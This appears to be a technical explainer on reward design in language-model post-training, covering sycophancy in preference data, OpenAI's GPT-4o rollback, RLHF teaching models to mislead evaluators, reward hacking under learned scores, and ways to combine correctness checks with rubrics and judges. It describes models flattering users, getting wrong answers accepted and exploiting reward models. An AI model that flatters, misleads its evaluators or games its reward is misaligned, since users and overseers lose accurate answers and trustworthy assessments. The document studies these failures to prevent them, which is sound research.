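Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed human comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. The researchers predicted which response in each pair the rater had preferred, using 23 features of the pair. Other things being equal, raters preferred truthful responses, but they also preferred responses that matched the user's beliefs, which was consistently among the most predictive features.

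Agreement isn't always a fault, because the user may be right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to grade both how far a response agrees with the user and whether the user's claim deserves agreement, across three sets of human comparisons. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed with the user more or less than the alternative did.

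| Dataset | More agreeable (%) | Equally agreeable (%) | Less agreeable (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by users of a public website | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. When users made valid factual claims, raters favoured the more agreeable response by about 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Anthropic raters favoured it by 3.4 points, and Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The bias therefore depends a good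 deal on who is rating and what they are judging.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, training can greatly amplify a weak preference. In the Anthropic data, excluding ties, the odds that the preferred response was the more agreeable one were 35.5 to 24.9. A Bradley-Terry model that learned only this preference would score the more agreeable response about 0.355 higher. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of an agreeable response by $\exp(3.55)$, or about 35. For Community Alignment, the factor would be only 2.7. Real reward models also learn when agreement is appropriate, so these figures illustrate how strong the amplification can be but don't predict how sycophantic a trained model will be.

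OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. A weighted sum of rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest response 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 10%, the honest response wins by 0.92 to 0.64. At 40%, the flattering one wins by 0.76 to 0.68, even though neither reward has changed. (OpenAI has not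 published its actual weights.)

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on a reward for being liked, because both have the same bias. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with behaviour as a reason to block a release.

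Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data to include enough cases where the user needs correcting. They didn't test either remedy, but the contrast between Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena suggests the choice of raters and prompts matters. Better preference data wouldn't remove every source of sycophancy. Across 14 models they tested without further training, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

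### Wrong answers that convince people

Raters can also prefer a wrong answer because they believe it is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training makes this more common. The researchers chose programming problems and questions about written passages, because a program could determine which answers were correct. They recruited skilled people from universities and a freelancing website to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

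The study measured how often answers were correct, how often people approved of them, and how often people misjudged them. It also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, using only the problems that both versions of the model got wrong so that a change in which problems remained unsolved could not distort the comparison. The paper reports that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks, even though nobody intended to train it to mislead.

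Approval can rise without any gain in correctness. Suppose half of a model's answers are right both before and after training, and people always accept 90% of the right ones. If they accept 30% of the wrong answers before training and 50% afterwards, total approval rises from 60% to 70%. A developer who looked only at approval would see an improvement, although the model is no more accurate and its mistakes are harder to spot.

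This problem remains even if the reward model predicts people's judgements perfectly. New comparisons from the same raters wouldn't solve it either, because the raters would accept the same convincing mistakes. To correct the reward, developers need evidence that the raters didn't have, such as the result of running the program.

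## Using both kinds of reward in one training programme

Most developers want one model that can both solve maths problems and write a letter of condolence, so they need both kinds of reward. They can choose one kind for each prompt, as DeepSeek-R1's developers did, or give every response both a correctness check and a learned preference score. Choosing one per prompt is simple. Using both can help more, but adding them together, which is the obvious method, often gains little or nothing.

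### One reward for each prompt

The usual rule is to check outputs against a reference answer or a set of tests where one exists, and to use a learned score everywhere else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a programme that follows this rule. Lambert writes that Alibaba copied the recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models.

| Stage | Data | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | thousands of examples of readable reasoning | none |
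| Reinforcement learning | mainly reasoning problems | checks, plus the share of words in the target language |
| Fine-tuning | about 800,000 samples, three quarters of them reasoning | none |
| Reinforcement learning, first 1,300 steps | reasoning problems | checks, plus the language reward |
| Reinforcement learning, last 400 steps | reasoning problems and general prompts | checks for reasoning, learned scores for the rest, plus the language reward |

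DeepSeek added the preference reward late in the final stage and used it for less than a quarter of that stage, because it found that training with this reward for more steps may lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it used no learned reward models on reasoning problems.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) shows how fast such a collapse can be. The researchers trained a policy on a learned score alone, using mathematics problems whose answers are hard for a program to compare. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH-500 was about 75% at step 50, below 20% at step 100 and close to zero by step 150. Training with the same reward model on problems with easily checked answers caused no collapse. The safe number of steps depends on the reward model and the prompts, so DeepSeek's 400 steps are not a general limit.

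DeepSeek's "preference" reward also relied little on human judgements. An earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared responses for helpfulness. It judged each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear average preference. The chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, which should limit any bias towards long answers. The helpfulness score depends only on the part of the response after the reasoning. A separate safety model scores the reasoning as well. It was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

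*DeepSeek-R1* writes the total reward as a sum of terms for reasoning, general prompts and language, but only one of the first two applies to any given prompt. A mathematics problem gets the reasoning term, while a request for a letter gets the general one. GRPO then standardises rewards within each prompt's group of responses. Each letter is compared only with other letters for the same prompt, so the correctness check and the preference score don't need a common scale.

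Olmo 3, like *Tulu 3*, does preference training before RLVR. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a rule-based check with SymPy gives each mathematics answer a reward of 1 or 0. For code, the team tried both rewarding the share of tests passed and giving a reward only when every test passed. The reinforcement learning also goes beyond checkable problems by including general chat prompts from Tulu 3's data, with 7,129 for the version that reasons at length and 18,955 for the version that answers directly.

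Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, describe a newer programme and try it on several open models, including GLM-4.7-Flash. They cite the reports on two other open models, DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash, as signs that large-scale training now uses similar rewards. Their 13,000 prompts are roughly 5,000 instructions with explicit constraints, 5,000 writing tasks and 3,000 requests for help with a decision. A language model judges every response, and code also checks the response if the prompt contains a rule that a program can test, such as a word limit. The reward therefore differs from prompt to prompt, but for many prompts it includes both the model's judgement and a code check.

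### Adding a score to a check

Lambert notes that developers can add a reward model's score to a check, though most recipes for checkable problems leave it out. The score can distinguish between two right answers or two wrong ones, which a check can't do, so the policy can learn even from a group of answers that are all wrong.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question about the sum of the primes below 20. One of the wrong responses explains its reasoning very clearly but counts 1 as a prime, so its answer is 78.

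| Response | Check | Preference score | Sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well written | +1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.36 |
| Right, terse | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.39 |
| Wrong, well written | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | +0.39 |
| Wrong, messy | −1 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −1.36 |

The correctness check scores the terse right answer 2 points higher than the well-written wrong one, but the preference score favours the wrong answer by 4 points. The update therefore makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

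The problem comes from how widely the preference scores spread, not from their arbitrary zero point. Adding 5 to all four scores would change nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. An algorithm with one baseline for the whole batch would leave a different constant in each prompt's rewards, which makes the update noisier. A check that gives 1 and 0 would make things worse here, because it separates right from wrong by only 1 point instead of 2. The choice between +1/−1 and 1/0 makes no difference to GRPO when the check is the only reward, but it matters once a preference score is added.

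Giving the check any weight above 2 would rank both right answers first in this group. To guarantee this in general, the gap between the check's two weighted values has to exceed the range of the preference scores, but preference scores have no fixed range.

*R2IF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with bounded scores. It trains models to call software tools, and adds two measures of the reasoning to a check of whether the call exactly matches the reference. The check has a weight of 3, and each of the other terms can vary by at most 1 within a group, so an exactly right call always scores higher than a wrong one. One of the two measures gives credit only for calls that match exactly, except where the right answer is to call no tool. On a standard test of tool use, Llama-3.2-3B scored 72.2 with the combination and 64.3 with the check alone. The combination raised Qwen2.5-7B's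 score by only 1.5 points and lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's by 2.3.

### Putting correctness first

Another remedy is to standardise the check and the score separately before adding them, as a method called GDPO does. This puts both on the same scale but doesn't guarantee that right answers rank above wrong ones. If the terse right answer had the lowest score in the group, the well-written wrong one had the highest, and the other two scores were halfway between, the wrong answer would again rank above the terse one. This could happen even if the scores differed by only a few hundredths, because standardising enlarges small differences.

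Tao and colleagues instead give right and wrong answers separate bands. Let $u$ be a response's position among the responses with the same check result, from 0 for the lowest learned score to 1 for the highest. The reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the check accepts the answer}\\ -\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if it rejects the answer}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, their setting for easily checked problems, right answers get between 0.95 and 1.05 and wrong ones between −0.05 and 0.05.

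Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, use only the order of the responses. They rank the right answers above the wrong ones and use the learned score to order the responses within each set. The response with rank $\rho$ in a group of $G$ gets the advantage

$$A=2-(\rho-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

which always runs from +2 for the best response to −2 for the worst, unless there are ties. The next table applies each method to the four responses about primes.

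| Response | Raw sum | Standardised separately | Separate bands | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well written | +1.36 | +2.10 | +1.09 | +2.00 |
| Right, terse | −0.39 | +0.12 | +0.90 | +0.67 |
| Wrong, well written | +0.39 | −0.12 | −0.90 | −0.67 |
| Wrong, messy | −1.36 | −2.10 | −1.09 | −2.00 |

Both teams compared a check, a learned score and combinations of the two on the same mathematics problems. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and averaged accuracy over four tests, while Pronesti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged accuracy over seven.

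| Reward | Tao and colleagues | Pronesti and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 58.3 | 37.4 |
| Learned score only | 56.4 | 36.4 |
| Sum, equal weights | 58.7 | 37.5 |
| Sum, 80% or 90% of the weight on the check | 55.9 | 39.5 |
| Sum, 80% or 90% of the weight on the score | 57.6 | 36.0 |
| Sum, each standardised separately | not tested | 37.6 |
| Correctness first | 62.0 | 42.1 |

Adding the two rewards with equal weight was hardly better than using the correctness check alone in either experiment, while the methods that put correctness first gained 3.7 and 4.7 points. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a 494-million-parameter model did worse on GSM8K with a mix of 10% step-level reward and 90% outcome reward than with either reward alone.

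Pronesti and colleagues credit their gain to the strict priority of the check, but their own results make that doubtful. Their learned scores lie between 0 and 1, so a sum with equal weights can't rank a wrong answer above a right one either, yet the model trained on that sum scored only 37.5. The gain may instead come from the evenly spaced advantages or the treatment of groups with no right answer. Chance may also have contributed, because each mathematics result comes from a single training run.

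The reward models in both experiments measure much the same thing as the correctness check, only less reliably. Tao's learned from mathematics solutions whose answers a program could check, and the one in Pronesti's experiment scores the steps of a solution. Neither experiment used a score for human taste. A score for warmth or style could conflict with correctness far more often, so a plain sum of the two rewards might do worse.

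Putting correctness first limits reward hacking but doesn't stop it. When Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times as long, both methods raised the learned score and made the responses much longer.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Learned score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, normal length of training | 76.4 | 0.65 | 410 |
| Sum, three times as long | 74.8 | 0.91 | 981 |
| Ranks, normal length of training | 78.1 | 0.64 | 395 |
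| Ranks, three times as long | 77.6 | 0.77 | 740 |

If the check rejects every response in a group, the learned score alone decides the update. Under the ranking method, the best-scoring wrong answer then gets +2, the most a right answer can get. Narrow bands also do little to limit the learned score's effect if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales a band of ±0.05 up to the usual size. Relying on the learned score can be useful when the check is too strict. On problems with awkward answers, the score of Tao's model fell from 48.2 to 47.4 after training on the check alone, but rose to 56.8 with the banded reward. But if the answers are all wrong, the policy learns to write whichever kind of wrong answer the reward model scores highest.

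Tao and colleagues also multiply each prompt's rewards by a weight between 0.4 and 3, which is larger when the learned scores vary more. They report that this raised the average from 60.8 to 62.0. But if GRPO standardises the rewards afterwards, it cancels any weight shared by the whole group, so the gain is hard to explain unless their code applies the weight after standardising.

### Comparing a free-form answer with a reference

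Many questions have a definite answer that a program can't easily compare with a model's response. In *Expanding RL with Verifiable Rewards Across Diverse Domains*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 60.3% of the reference answers to real exam questions in mathematics, and 45.4% across many subjects, were a single number or expression. They use a language model to grade the rest.

The grader gets the question, the reference answer and the last line of the response, and reports only whether the two answers match. Two large models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed almost perfectly on this task, with a kappa above 0.86. Su and colleagues then trained a smaller 7-billion-parameter grader on the Qwen model's verdicts.

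The reward can be hard, meaning the grader's verdict of 1 or 0, or soft, meaning roughly the probability the grader assigns to "match". If that probability is 0.95 for one answer and 0.55 for another, both get a hard reward of 1, but their soft rewards are about 0.95 and 0.55. The table gives accuracy after training Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE.

| Reward | Mathematics | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|
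| No training | 43.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule: the response contains the reference answer | 57.2 | 24.2 |
| Rule: share of words in common | 41.7 | 20.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter grader, 1 or 0 | 62.5 | 27.3 |
| 7-billion-parameter grader, soft score | 62.2 | 31.2 |

The grader clearly outperformed the rule, especially with more data. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy across many subjects rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the grader but fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule.

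The evidence for soft scores is weaker. Across many subjects, they gained 3.9 points with REINFORCE and 1.9 with its leave-one-out variant, but nothing with a third algorithm, REINFORCE++. On mathematics, they gained nothing with any of the three. Su and colleagues suggest that the grader's confidence is so high in mathematics that the soft and hard scores are nearly the same. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also seems to have graded the tests, and the small grader was trained on that model's verdicts, so a policy that learned to exploit the small grader's quirks might have scored well without answering more accurately.

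The quality of a soft score depends on how the answer is compared with the reference. Scoring answers by the words they shared with the reference made the mathematics model worse than no training, probably because a correct answer that includes a sentence of explanation has few words in common with a short reference.

### Rubrics

A letter of condolence has no reference answer, but a developer can still write down what a good one should do. In Weng's programme, GPT-5 writes a list of weighted criteria for each prompt before training starts. During training, another language model judges each criterion separately as met, partly met or not met, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The rubric score $s_r$ is the weighted average. The judge also gives the whole response a mark out of 10, which becomes an overall score $s_g$ between 0 and 1. Small programs test any explicit rules, and $s_c$ is the share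 that the response passes. The reward is

$$R=\frac{s_r+s_c+\alpha s_g}{2+\alpha}$$

or $(s_r+\alpha s_g)/(1+\alpha)$ if the prompt has no testable rules. All the parts lie between 0 and 1, so none of them can swamp the rest as an unbounded score can.

Suppose the rubric for the letter gives weight 3 to mentioning the father, 2 to offering specific help and 1 to avoiding stock phrases. A letter that meets the first criterion, half meets the second and fails the third scores $(3+1+0)/6=0.67$. If it also stays under the 200-word limit and the judge gives it 8 out of 10, its reward at $\alpha=1$ is $(0.67+1+0.8)/3=0.82$. Only the word count is an objective check. A language model still makes the other judgements, although the rubric makes them narrower and easier to inspect.

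Weng and colleagues reduced $\alpha$ from 1 to 0 over 800 steps because they expected the overall mark to become less useful once all responses were decent. They also compared the parts of the reward by training the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same prompts. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers on WritingBench.

| Reward in training | IFEval | WritingBench |
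|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall mark | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall mark | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall mark and code checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The preference reward model improved writing about as much as the rubric did, but it didn't teach the model to follow explicit instructions. Adding the code checks raised IFEval by 3.5 points and hardly changed writing. This fits the idea that each reward mainly improves what it measures, and is a good argument for using both. With the full reward, GLM-4.7-Flash's average over five tests rose from 63.9 to 71.9.

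The code checks also make the reward steadier. When Weng and colleagues scored the same responses ten times, a response's advantage changed sign 18.6% of the time without the checks and 11.8% with them. The main drawback is the added computing time. With their stronger judge, each training step took 43.5% longer than with rule-based rewards, even though scoring overlapped with generating new responses.

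Rubrics don't always beat a preference score. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that policies trained on a strong reward model did better at chat and creative writing than published models trained on checklists or on word overlap with a reference answer. One Llama model was about 13 points ahead of its word-overlap counterpart. These models also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the rewards than Weng's. Rubric quality also matters. When Weng and colleagues used an open model instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics, the rubric score's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.0 to 75.0. With the overall mark and the code checks included, accuracy fell only from 85.1 to 84.5.

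### Judges that reason before they score

A preference reward model scores a response in one step, but a language model can instead write out an analysis of the response before giving a verdict. Developers can train this kind of judge with a final-answer reward. They show it responses whose relative quality they already know, let it reason, and reward it if its verdict is right. *OpenReward* (2025) describes two such judges. JudgeLRM gets rewards for the correct verdict and the correct format. J1 turns both checkable and open-ended prompts into judging tasks with a known answer. The judge's verdicts are checked against known answers only during its own training, not when it later scores new responses.

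Written reasoning seems to help. *Aletheia* (2026) compared ways to train judges of computer code, and for models with 7 billion parameters, written reasoning mattered more for accuracy on fixed sets of programs than any other choice it tested. But in tests by Huang and colleagues, checkers that reasoned in writing were easier to fool, so the more accurate judge may not be the safer one to train against.

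### Dividing by the standard deviation when rewards are graded

Soft scores, rubrics and judges give graded rewards rather than a check's two values, and GRPO's standardisation removes differences in how widely those rewards are spread. Suppose three letters get rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three others get 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The first set includes a bad letter and an excellent one, and the second set's letters are nearly equal, but both sets get the same advantages after standardising. Weng and colleagues subtract the mean but multiply by a fixed number, 6, instead of dividing by the standard deviation.

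| Rewards | Standardised | Mean subtracted, times 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −3, 0, +3 |
| 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −0.3, 0, +0.3 |

In May 2026 they reported a test of this choice on a 7-billion-parameter model. The versions with and without the division began alike, but the one without it then improved faster and peaked higher, both in training reward and on IFEval. This is probably because a difference of 0.05 between two letters is often noise in the judge's marks, and the division amplifies that noise. The result is a reason to test the division, but it doesn't prove that the division always hurts, because it comes from one diagnostic run with a weaker judge than in their main experiments.

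*Olmo 3* also leaves out the division, because dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. This extra weight helped in Gu's experiments with a plain right/wrong reward, where a small spread means the problem is very easy or very hard. With graded rewards, a small spread may only mean that the responses are about equally good. Pronesti and colleagues' ranking method has the same weakness as standardising, since it would give the three nearly equal letters advantages of −2, 0 and +2.

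Leaving out the division brings back the problem of scale, even for developers who use only one kind of reward per prompt. If preference scores typically differ by 3 points within a group and checked rewards by 1, letters will affect the policy about three times as strongly as mathematics problems. Developers then have to scale the rewards to a common range themselves, as Weng and colleagues do by keeping every part between 0 and 1.
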